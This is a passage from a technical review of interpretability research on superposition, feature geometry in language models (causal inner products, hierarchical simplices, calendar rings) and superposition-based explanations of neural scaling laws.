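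The code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their network appears to be an instance of that construction. However, the trained network handles continuous values instead of Boolean ones, has one layer and no error correction, and systematically underestimates its outputs. It also computes one function of each feature separately, whereas the ANDs in Hänni and colleagues' construction combine features.

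They also say that until very recently no toy model had learned to compute in superposition through training. That seems too strong, because the absolute-value network of 2022 learned its shared neurons by gradient descent on a squared-error loss. That network had a ReLU on its outputs, which could remove negative interference, while the 50-neuron network has a linear decoder. So a fourth-power loss isn't a general requirement for learning to compute with shared neurons.

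In 2025 Adler, Dan Alistarh and Shavit trained two-layer networks on sparse lists of ANDs and found output channels in the signs of the learned weights. In 2026 Gibson reported a one-layer network that learned binary codes for identifying which of its inputs are active. All of these networks are small and trained on artificial data. It is still unknown whether deeper networks learn similar codes, and whether they develop anything like the error-correction layers they would need according to the theory.

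## 2024 to 2026: feature geometry in language models and with correlated features

Most of the shapes in the toy models, from the pentagon to the Persian rug, come from data in which features turn on and off independently. Words and concepts in real text aren't independent. "December" occurs with "Christmas" far more often than chance would predict, and every dog is an animal. When features are independent, the toy models predict that their directions will spread out to keep overlaps small. Researchers studying the insides of language models have reported other patterns: related features that point in similar directions, categories nested inside one another, and the months of the year arranged in a ring.

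All these reports compare directions by their angles, and the angles themselves depend on a choice.

### Angles depend on the inner product

A language model turns the text so far into a final activation vector $h$ and has an output vector $\gamma_y$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $e^{h\cdot\gamma_y}$. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used this formula to make the linear representation hypothesis precise. They treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays fixed, such as the gender that separates "king" from "queen" and "man" from "woman". The model represents the concept linearly if the differences between the output vectors of such pairs are all positive multiples of one direction $c$.

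The same direction then works as a probe. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are

$$h\cdot(\gamma_{\text{queen}}-\gamma_{\text{king}})=\alpha\,h\cdot c,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

Steering the model means adding a vector $s$ to $h$. This changes the gender of the next word if $s\cdot c$ is positive, and leaves the language unchanged if $s$ has inner product zero with the direction for English versus French. So the best vector for steering gender need not be parallel to the gender direction.

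Now take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace every $\gamma_y$ by $A\gamma_y$ and every $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$. All the products $h\cdot\gamma_y$ stay the same, and so do all the model's predictions. But the angles between concepts can change. Suppose the gender direction is $(1,0)$ and the language direction is $(0,1)$. The matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns them into $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. Since the training loss depends only on the predictions, it cannot prefer one version to the other.

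Park and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the inner product by its meaning. In a causal inner product, any two concepts that can vary freely of one another are perpendicular. To find one, they assumed that the gender of a word picked at random from the vocabulary says nothing about its language, and likewise for other such pairs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary, one inner product that fits is

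$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

Continuing the example, put "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}=4\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the causal inner product of $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is zero, so the two concepts are perpendicular again. The matrix also supplies the steering vector, $\Sigma^{-1}c$. The conditions don't settle everything, however. In $m$ dimensions they leave $m$ numbers free, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing these, so they took the simplest option.

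The same freedom exists in toy models whose decoder has its own weights, such as the one Cowsik and colleagues analysed. Multiplying the encoder by $A$ and the decoder by $A^{-1}$ can turn a regular pentagon into a lopsided one without changing the output. This keeps opposite directions opposite, flat arrangements flat, and features in the same order around a ring, but it does not preserve right angles. The original toy model lacks this freedom because it reuses $W$ as its decoder, which fixes all angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

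The causal inner product also conflicts with superposition. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product. If a model represents more than $m$ concepts that can all vary independently of one another, no exact causal inner product exists. At best, the concepts' directions are nearly perpendicular, as in the toy models.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta whose output vectors have 4,096 dimensions. The concepts included verb endings, plurals, gender, capital letters and pairs of languages. For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the vector differences within the remaining pairs, and checked whether the omitted pair's difference pointed the same way. It matched the average direction much more closely than random word pairs did for every concept except the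 relation of a thing to its parts. Under the estimated causal inner product, the directions for most concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as the verb endings, were not.

The directions could also be used to read and steer the model. The direction from French to Spanish separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not. For the prompt "Long live the", adding enough of the gender steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The ordinary inner product worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, but in Google's Gemma-2B only the causal inner product gave sensible angles.

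The experiments are good evidence that many concepts have directions at a model's output. They provide little evidence about crowding, because 27 concepts fit easily in 4,096 dimensions. They also didn't cover intermediate layers, where most interpretability researchers look for features.

### Categories as simplices, and a warning about high dimensions

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to features such as "is an animal", which has no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". They gave each such feature a vector with a definite length as well as a direction, so a category with $k$ possible values has $k$ vectors. They proved that these vectors form a simplex with $k$ corners (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can be given contexts that produce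 every possible distribution over the values.

For hierarchies, the theory predicts that the vector for a narrower concept equals the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular part. The vector for "mammal", for example, should equal the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals. "Perpendicular" is again defined by the causal inner product.

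Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They compared a chart of the distances between concepts in WordNet with a chart of the cosine similarities between their vectors in Gemma-2B, and used shuffled vectors as a control.

These simplices differ from the polytopes of the 2022 report, even where the shapes share a name. A simplex with $k$ corners spans $k-1$ dimensions, or $k$ counting its position relative to the origin, so its corners need not be packed into too few dimensions. In superposition, by contrast, a pentagon represents five features in two dimensions. Simplices can also appear for reasons unrelated to sparse features. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that the final layers of image classifiers tend towards a simplex during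 training, with one corner per class, an effect called neural collapse, and that other researchers have derived a similar geometry for next-word prediction.

A more damaging objection is that the patterns may be almost unavoidable. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, which critiques both papers, found the same right angles and polytopes nearly everywhere, including where they shouldn't appear.

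It is easy to see how this could happen. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of some tetrahedron, and in thousands of dimensions four points almost never lie in one plane. The right angles between levels can be equally cheap. Suppose each word has its own perpendicular unit vector, with no meaning in it at all. Let the vector for "animal" be the average over 100 animal words, and let "mammal" be the average over 20 of them. Then

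$$a\cdot b=20\times\frac1{100}\times\frac1{20}=\frac1{100}=a\cdot a,$$

where $a$ is the vector for "animal" and $b$ the vector for "mammal". So $a\cdot(b-a)=0$, exactly as the theory predicts, simply because every mammal word is also on the list of animal words.

Park and colleagues did not use plain averages, so this example doesn't account for their measurements, but it does affect which control would be convincing. Shuffling the finished concept vectors would destroy the pattern even in the meaningless example. A stricter control would shuffle the word vectors first and then re-estimate every concept from its list of words. If the right angles remained, they would come from the nested lists and not from the model.

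### Rings of weekdays and months

The toy models also assume that a feature varies only in strength along one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged this assumption in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They allowed a feature to take values in several dimensions and asked when such a feature cannot be broken down into simpler ones.

By their definition a multidimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts $a$ and $b$ in one of two ways:

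1. The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
2. The feature is a mixture of two kinds of input that never coincide, and on one kind $b$ is always zero. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog is a mixture.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. The standard example is a set of points spread evenly around a circle. Their horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other however the axes are turned, because each horizontal position allows at most two vertical ones. Also, no straight line contains more than two of the points.

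Seven exact points on a circle would fail the strict definition, though, because a line passes through two of them, which makes the set a mixture. Engels and colleagues also defined two graded versions. One measures how much information $a$ carries about $b$ at the best rotation, and the other measures the largest share of active inputs that lie close to a single line. That share is two in seven for equally frequent points in a regular heptagon and two in three for the corners of a triangle.

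Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. Using two directions at once for every point on a circle would incur a higher sparsity penalty, so an autoencoder tends to learn many directions around the circle instead. They therefore grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result in two dimensions. In GPT-2, they found rings of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found rings of weekdays and months.

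Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems in calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward a number of days from a given weekday. On a ring, adding two days is a turn of $2\times\frac{360}{7}\approx103$ degrees, and the count wraps around from Sunday to Monday. When they moved the hidden state along the circle, the model's output changed predictably. This showed that the model uses the plane of the ring, which a plot of the ring could not establish. In Mistral 7B, the ring also reflected continuous time rather than just seven separate labels.

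Part of this fits earlier toy-model theory. At any one word, at most one weekday is usually active, and Chen and colleagues had proved that regular polygons are critical points when features never occur together. But in their result, the loss is the same for every order of the features around the polygon. Seven features can go around a ring in 360 orders (counting mirror images as one), so a toy model with independent features predicts at most a heptagon, and the calendar order needs another explanation.

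Engels and colleagues proposed a revised superposition hypothesis, in which the activation vector is a sum

$$h=\sum_i V_i f_i.$$

Here each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature with one or a few coordinates, and each matrix $V_i$ places it in its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. This version is stricter than the original hypothesis. One can always break a two-dimensional feature into one-dimensional pieces, but the new version also specifies which pieces belong together. The paper doesn't claim that the rings are nonlinear in every sense. A ring is curved, but it lies in a flat plane that a linear map can read.

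The same is true of more strongly curved features. Adam Yedidia found in 2023 that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a word's position form a helix. The helix needs three dimensions, one for the distance along it and two for the turn, so no single direction in that space captures the curve.

### Correlated pairs in 2022

Elhage and colleagues had already tested correlated sets of features, which switched on together but had independent values, and anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature was on at a time.

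With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles and made features from different pairs opposites. To see why, suppose features are either on or off, and the two members of each pair turn on together with probability $p$, independently of the other pair. If the members of a pair point in opposite directions, they cancel whenever the pair is on, and the expected squared error is $4p$, no better than storing nothing. If each feature is instead opposite a member of the other pair, they cancel only when both pairs are on, and the error is $4p^2$. Anticorrelated features pointed in opposite directions, which causes no error if they are never on together.

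Three correlated pairs don't fit into two dimensions this neatly. In that case, the network put the two features of each pair side by side, and when features were less sparse, it merged them and stored only their sum. For rare features with uniform values, merging loses only an eighth of a pair's variance.

The 2022 report did not claim that related features never overlap, but the correlations it studied were simple. Prieto and colleagues point out that all the principal components of the data in those experiments had substantial variance, so no small set of directions summarised the data well. Three separate pairs of features, for instance, have three equally important sums, and two dimensions can't capture all three.

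### When interference helps

In real text, by contrast, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation in which words occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 toy model on such data. They used the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common ones such as prepositions, and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia.

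Interference can help reconstruct correlated features, although the usual account treats it as noise that the ReLU and a negative bias have to remove. If two on/off words always appear together, and both are stored along one dimension with weight $1/\sqrt2$, each output is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. This is exactly right without any ReLU, and half of it comes from interference. With independent features, the same weights give McGrath's "confused" solution, in which the two can't be distinguished.

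In general, the best $W^\top W$ for a linear network with mean-centered features is the projection $P$ onto the $m$ leading principal components. If the data has no variance outside these components, the reconstruction is perfect and the interference on feature $i$ is $(1-P_{ii})x_i$, a multiple of the feature's true value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and they call features linearly superposed if their directions overlap but a linear decoder can still read them.

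A ring appears when correlations follow the calendar. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are and fades smoothly with distance. The two leading principal components are then a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year, so the directions are

$$w_i=\frac1{\sqrt6}\,(\cos 30^\circ i,\ \sin 30^\circ i),\qquad i=1,\dots,12.$$

January lies beside February because they occur together and each helps reconstruct the other. If a text mentions all twelve months, their vectors add up to zero. If the network also keeps the components with two cycles per year, the ring bends out of its plane. Prieto and colleagues saw a similar undulation in their network's learned months. So curved arrangements can come from features that each have one direction.

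They first tested twelve artificial months with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same ring as a linear network. With six to ten, it placed the months in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each month its own dimension. The switch at six makes sense because six is the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart.

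Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours the ring for another reason. Filtering out interference requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of stored features. The squared weights of a projection onto $m$ dimensions sum to only $m$. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum would be about 50 times as large if every word were stored by filtering.

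The Wikipedia networks matched both predictions. At $m=200$ the words formed clear clusters such as verbs, names and sports. At $m=800$ the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. The months formed a ring at $m=1000$, with "Christmas" close to "December". Networks trained on different web text produced a ring of weekdays.

A linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance of the months. This alone doesn't show that their overlaps help, since words with almost separate dimensions would score just as well. "Christmas" gives better evidence that overlaps help. When it is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it at about 0.2 instead of 1, but the other words improve the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the real passages that contain it. "Beatles" depends even more on its context. The network hardly reconstructs the word alone, but explains more than half of the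 word's variance in real passages, where the band members' surnames tend to appear too. If those surnames appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the bias keep the output for "Beatles" from turning on.

Constructive interference has not replaced filtering. Of the 4,595 words that passed the lenient recoverability test at 800 dimensions, only 522, mostly frequent ones, passed it with a linear decoder. Even words whose variance the network mostly fails to explain cluster with related words, so a feature's sensible position doesn't mean that the network has stored it accurately.

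### Geometry that comes from the task

Some rings appear without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, and another to give the compass direction from one American city to another. No number or city tended to occur with any other, but the first network still arranged the numbers in rings, and the second arranged the cities in a map. In the city network, a linear probe fitted on some cities explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of held-out cities.

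Prieto and colleagues explain these shapes by what a direction encodes. It can encode a presence-coding feature, which records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", or a value-coding feature, which records a number, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores two coordinates of each city along two directions, a plot of the cities has to look like a map. This shape doesn't come from superposition, because the directions need not overlap.

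They checked that the networks used these directions by keeping only the value-coding part of the embeddings, or removing it:

| Embedding | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding part only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding part removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Value coding is harder to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis than the month ring is. In the toy models, doubling a feature's value means that more of the feature is present, whereas doubling the cosine of an angle gives either the cosine of a different angle or a number outside the cosine's range of −1 to 1.

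### Does real geometry refute the polytopes?

Language models have clusters, hierarchies and rings where the toy models had pentagons and perpendicular pairs. This could mean that language models contradict the toy models, or that the same training objective produces different shapes from different data. Prieto and colleagues kept the 2022 network and its squared-error loss, changed the data, and got clusters and rings, which favours the second explanation. In their artificial month data, changing only the width turned a ring into opposite pairs. The experiments weaken the prediction that regular polytopes would carry over from the toy models, but few people held it firmly, and Elhage and colleagues had themselves doubted it.

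Training does not always push feature directions apart. It does so when features are independent, and anyone who uses small overlaps to recognise features in a language model is assuming that independence.

But an autoencoder that reproduces lists of words is very different from a language model. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a ring of months in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which also rewards storing co-occurrence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) similarly attributes hierarchies to word statistics. Co-occurrence and calendar arithmetic are both plausible causes of the rings in Mistral and Llama, and they could easily act together. A model might learn the ring from its training text and then use it to count days. Engels and colleagues' interventions show that the ring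 is in use, but not where it came from or whether it consists of seven overlapping features or a single feature with two coordinates. The finding that positions between weekdays are meaningful somewhat favours two coordinates.

Much of the evidence for clusters and rings in language models also comes from sparse autoencoders, which assume that activations are sums of a few directions. Anyone who counted the directions they learn around a ring would mistake one feature for many. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points do almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score is poor evidence that the directions belong to the network. The calendar rings are more reliable than most such findings because random directions are unlikely to put twelve months in order, though these are also the cases where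 researchers knew what shape to look for.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues still regard sparse coding as a reasonable way to find features with several dimensions, if one looks for groups of directions instead of single ones. The recovery theory of 2026 addresses a separate mathematical problem, whether data determines a unique set of directions. The experiments on word lists avoid both difficulties because the features are known. Park and colleagues' tests with word pairs also avoid them, because the researchers chose the concepts beforehand.

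Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern in which its features co-occur. For weekdays and months in ordinary text, this check can't show whether the ring they form comes from co-occurrence or from date arithmetic, because both follow the calendar. One could train a model on text that swaps the names of the months in descriptive passages but not in date arithmetic, and see which order the ring follows.

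## 2025 and 2026: overlap as an explanation of scaling laws

Interference adds to a network's loss, and wider networks have less interference. The toy models are therefore relevant beyond interpretability, to the question of why larger language models predict text better. Neural scaling laws are the empirical finding that a language model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word), falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$ and of the amount of training data $D$. In a well-known fit to DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models, the loss is a constant 1.69 plus one term proportional to $N^{-0.34}$ and another proportional to $D^{-0.28}$.

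Liu, Liu and Gore of MIT proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that overlapping features account for much of the improvement in models as they get larger.

### Weak and strong superposition

They kept the network of Elhage and colleagues but made all features equally important and varied how often each one is active. In the main version the activation probabilities follow a power law,

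$$p_i\ \propto\ i^{-\alpha},$$

so feature 1 is the most common and a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper decline. Word frequencies roughly follow this rule with $\alpha=1$, which is Zipf's law. They also tried frequencies that fell linearly or exponentially with rank.

Varying the weight decay changed the amount of superposition without changing the data, so their effects could be separated. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature directions during training, so only features that reduce the loss enough keep a direction. Negative weight decay makes the directions grow, so even rare features keep their directions.

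Under weak superposition, the network stores roughly the $m$ most frequent features without overlap and drops the rest. The loss comes from the dropped features, so it is proportional to

$$\sum_{i>m}p_i\ \sim\ m^{-(\alpha-1)}\qquad\text{for }\alpha>1.$$

The loss follows a power law because the frequencies do. With $\alpha=1.5$, doubling the width leaves 71 per cent of this loss, and with $\alpha=2$ it leaves half. If the frequencies fall exponentially, so does the loss. Under Zipf's law ($\alpha=1$), the loss doesn't follow a power law, because each doubling of the width removes about the same amount instead of the same fraction. For 50,000 features, a network of width 1,000 would drop features that make up 34 per cent of all activations, compared with 28 per cent at width 2,000 and 22 per cent at width 4,000.

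Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference. The loss then falls as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that aren't power laws.

### Why interference falls as 1/m

Take two unit vectors that point in random directions in $m$ dimensions, and turn the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. Their inner product is now the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/m$. Hence

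$$\mathbb E\big[(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\big]=\frac1m.$$

If $k$ other features are active with value 1, their contributions to the readout of feature $i$ have random signs, so the expected squared interference is $k/m$. Here is the result for $k=20$:

| Width $m$ | Mean squared overlap | Typical overlap | Squared interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.01 |
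| 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

Doubling the width halves the squared interference, but reduces the typical error by only 29 per cent. The rest of the loss does not change. If interference contributes 0.4 to a loss of 2.4 at width $m=1{,}000$, the loss is 2.2 at $m=2{,}000$ and 2.1 at $m=4{,}000$. Since the number of parameters in a transformer grows roughly as depth times the square of width, each doubling requires about four times as many parameters at the same depth.

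Random directions produce almost as little interference as optimal ones. With 50,000 features and a width of 1,000, the lowest mean squared overlap possible under the Welch argument is only 2 per cent below the value for random vectors. This is why the law depends so little on the data, as long as the network spreads many more features than dimensions evenly through the space.

The derivation leaves out the ReLU and the bias, which remove some of the interference. Guo and colleagues included both and still found a loss that falls as $1/m$, provided the layer is wide enough to represent every feature. Language models instead have a softmax at the output, which turns the token scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues claim that this doesn't change the scaling, and a calculation for small errors supports the claim. If interference adds a small error $e_y$ to the score of each token $y$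 in an otherwise correct prediction, the expected loss rises by about half the variance of $e_y$ under the predicted probabilities, which is again quadratic in the overlaps.

The result is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma gives the number of vectors that fit within a fixed tolerance for overlap, while the $1/m$ law describes how the average overlap among a given, large number of features shrinks as $m$ grows.

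### When frequencies are steep

An even spread is wasteful if a few features account for nearly all activations. In the extreme case only one feature ever occurs, and the network can store it with no loss at any width. With steep frequencies, trained networks do give frequent features more room, and the loss falls faster than $1/m$. The rule that Liu and colleagues propose for the exponent is

$$\max\{1,\ 2(\alpha-1)\}.$$

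The second term comes from the limit on equiangular tight frames, which can contain at most about $m^2/2$ vectors. Suppose the network handles about that many frequent features well, and the loss comes from the rest. Then it is proportional to

$$\sum_{i>m^2/2}p_i\ \sim\ m^{-2(\alpha-1)}.$$

One can read the maximum as a choice between two arrangements. Spreading features evenly is always possible and makes the loss fall as $1/m$. Giving priority to frequent features is better only when it lowers the loss faster, which happens above $\alpha=1.5$. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss at $\alpha=1.2$ and cuts it to a quarter at $\alpha=2$.

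This part of the theory is a guess guided by experiments. Equiangular tight frames of the maximum size rarely exist, and the slides for the paper's conference talk have a question mark beside the sum. The exponent of 1 is therefore robust to the details of the data only when the frequencies are fairly flat.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues applied the theory to language models by treating tokens as the features. A model's output matrix contains one vector for each token, usually tens of thousands of vectors in at most several thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open-weight models: Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and EleutherAI's Pythia. The models represented all their tokens with overlapping vectors, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The researchers then measured the loss on text from WikiText,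 C4, the Pile and BookCorpus. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as $m^{-0.91\pm0.04}$.

The measured overlaps are weaker evidence than the loss. Random vectors have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$ before any training, so finding that value shows only that the token vectors are spread out. The overlaps also depend on the choice of inner product, as Park and colleagues' analysis implies, while the loss does not.

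The exponent of the loss is more informative. It is 0.91, which is close to 1 but not an exact match. Doubling the width therefore leaves 53 per cent of the width-dependent loss, whereas an exponent of 1 would leave 50 per cent. If the stated margin is a standard error, 0.91 is a little more than two standard errors below 1.

Depth may explain the gap, because wider models in these families are usually deeper too. In the Chinchilla models, for example, the parameter count grew as $m^{2.52}$, so a loss term proportional to $N^{-0.34}$ corresponds to an exponent of about 0.86 in the width. But this calculation attributes the whole improvement to width. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 Chinchilla data points with separate terms for width, depth and data. The width exponent came out at $0.98\pm0.08$ and the depth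 exponent at $1.2\pm0.3$. With seven free parameters, the improvement can be divided among the terms in somewhat different ways, but the width exponent did move towards the predicted value once depth had its own term.

They attribute the depth term to averaging across layers rather than to superposition. Most middle layers of a language model make small, similar updates to the activations, and their errors seem to average out, which gives a loss proportional to one over the number of layers $\ell$. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) takes up the separate question of why the layers behave so similarly and tries to explain it through the attention mechanism.

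### From width to parameters

Scaling laws usually concern the total number of parameters. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derived that exponent from the other two. They write the loss that remains after long training as

$$\frac{c_m}{m}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell}+L_0,\qquad N\approx12\,m^2\ell.$$

For a fixed $N$, the loss is lowest when $m/\ell=c_m/(2c_\ell)$. At this ratio, width contributes twice as much loss as depth. Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, each as $N^{1/3}$, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. The exponent of 1/3 is very close to the 0.34 in the Chinchilla fit.

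That ratio also accounts for the figure of 0.86. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew only about as fast as $m^{0.52}$. If two thirds of the size-dependent loss falls as $m^{-1}$ and one third as $m^{-0.52}$, the combined exponent is about $\tfrac23+\tfrac13\times0.52=0.84$.

Liu and Gore hypothesize that the exponents are the same for a broad class of language models, and that data and architecture mainly change the coefficients, but they say this needs more verification. Their fits support it unevenly. For Pythia, they determined $c_m$, $c_\ell$ and $L_0$ from only six models. In Farseer, another model family they used, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so fitting cannot separate their effects.

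The theory also implies that overlap explains only part of the loss. If a developer divides computing power optimally between model size and training data, Liu and Gore's formula gives contributions from incomplete training, width and depth in the ratio 3:2:1. They attribute the width contribution to superposition, which would then account for a third of the reducible loss.

### Power laws in training time

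The loss also falls as a power of training time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, asked whether overlap affects that exponent as well. (This is a different group from the one that studied polygons in 2023.) Their network has to multiply each feature $x_i$ by a fixed importance $i^{-\beta}$. It computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top BWx+b),$$

where $W$ is a fixed random matrix with unit columns, and training changes only the $m\times m$ matrix $B$ and the bias. There are $n=1024$ features with frequencies proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and on average one is active at a time.

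For comparison they removed the bottleneck by setting $m=n$ and replacing $W$ with the identity matrix. They also removed the ReLU and the bias. The network then learns each feature separately, at a speed proportional to its frequency. After training time $t$ it has learned the features up to about $i=t^{1/\alpha}$. The remaining ones contribute

$$\sum_{i>t^{1/\alpha}}i^{-(\alpha+2\beta)}\ \sim\ t^{-(\alpha+2\beta-1)/\alpha}.$$

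For $\alpha=1.1$ and $\beta=0$ the exponent is only 0.09, so doubling the training time lowers the loss by 6 per cent. Experiments matched the formula.

With $m<n$, the exponent was close to 1 for every combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ they tried, at widths of 128, 256 and 512. Doubling the training time therefore roughly halved the reducible loss in the middle phase of training, before the narrow layer's limited capacity stopped further progress. Chen and colleagues attribute the uniform exponent to mixing. The random directions spread every feature over the whole of $B$, so the network learns rare and common features together instead of one after another. Plots of the loss on individual features support this, but they do not derive the value 1. Their linear analysis explains why the features improve at similar rates, but the exponent of 1 appears only when the ReLU and the bias are present.

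Since the network without superposition has neither, the comparison changes two things at once. The speed-up also depends on the range of importances. According to the formula, a network without superposition already reaches an exponent of 1 at $\beta=0.5$, whatever $\alpha$ is, and exceeds 1 for larger $\beta$. The main experiments stopped at $\beta=0.5$, where the advantage should disappear.

In language models, the exponent is below 1. Liu and Gore found values between 0.31 and 0.37 in four Pythia models, measuring training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They attribute a value of one third to the softmax, whose gradients become very small as predictions become confident, and they cite the model of Chen and colleagues as a sign that other classes of scaling behaviour exist. Jeff Gore co-authored both papers. Superposition may well speed up training in some networks,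 but it isn't currently the leading explanation of training-time scaling in language models, even within the group that proposed it.

### Tokens and hidden layers

Treating tokens as features is the most obvious weakness of the language-model test, and Liu and colleagues call the mapping naive. A model presumably represents many concepts that aren't single tokens. This is only partly a problem for the theory, because the mean squared overlap stays near $1/m$ however many features there are, as long as they far outnumber the dimensions. The frequencies of the features matter more. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law with $\alpha$ near 1, well below the switch at 1.5. If the frequencies of abstract concepts fall off more steeply, the theory predicts a larger exponent for them. Correlations between features are also a problem, because Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap between related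 words can reduce the loss.

Shi and colleagues object that measurements at the output layer can't identify what causes the loss to scale throughout the network. A model could have overlapping token vectors at its output and still make most of its errors in earlier layers, for reasons unrelated to overlap. The separate depth term partly addresses this objection by attributing some of the loss to processing, but the output matrix doesn't show how much interference there is in the middle layers.

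An outside group, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), took up the inverse-width idea in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* but pointed out that a toy model with a single bottleneck does not directly describe a deep network. They measured how strongly the whole network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs and how much the responses to different inputs overlap, then combined both into one number. They trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Among models of the same size, a lower number went with a lower loss from 10 million parameters upwards, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. The number mixes the strength of responses with their overlap and doesn't count features, so it supports the superposition account only indirectly.

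Their results on model shape are a more direct check but fit less well. The best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the number of parameters, which implies that width grew as about the 0.27 power. Liu and Gore predict one third for both. Their prediction is for large, well-trained models, and these were tiny, so the mismatch doesn't refute it. But if width and depth do contribute separate power laws, these results suggest that the loss falls more slowly with depth than with width.

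### Other theories with power laws

Most earlier theories attribute the power law to the data. Features, skills or tasks have power-law frequencies, a model learns the common ones first, and the exponent of the loss depends on the exponent of the data. The weak regime of the toy model works the same way. Liu and colleagues reply that language models are in the strong regime, and that the data-based theories usually assume a network wide enough to represent its features without overlap. Changing the frequencies should change the loss exponent on the data-based account, but mostly just the coefficient under strong superposition.

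Liu and Gore report that a theory based on language statistics predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of data. This matches early training, but the exponent is closer to one third later on. They suggest that the data determines the exponent while a model's predictions are still uncertain, and that the softmax determines it once they become confident.

Other theories derive power laws from fitting a smooth function on a curved surface of data. If the surface has $d$ dimensions, the exponent for the number of parameters is $4/d$, so the Chinchilla value would require about 12 dimensions. Liu and colleagues doubt that this account describes strong superposition, because inputs with $n$ independent features would have $d=n$ and the exponent would be close to zero.

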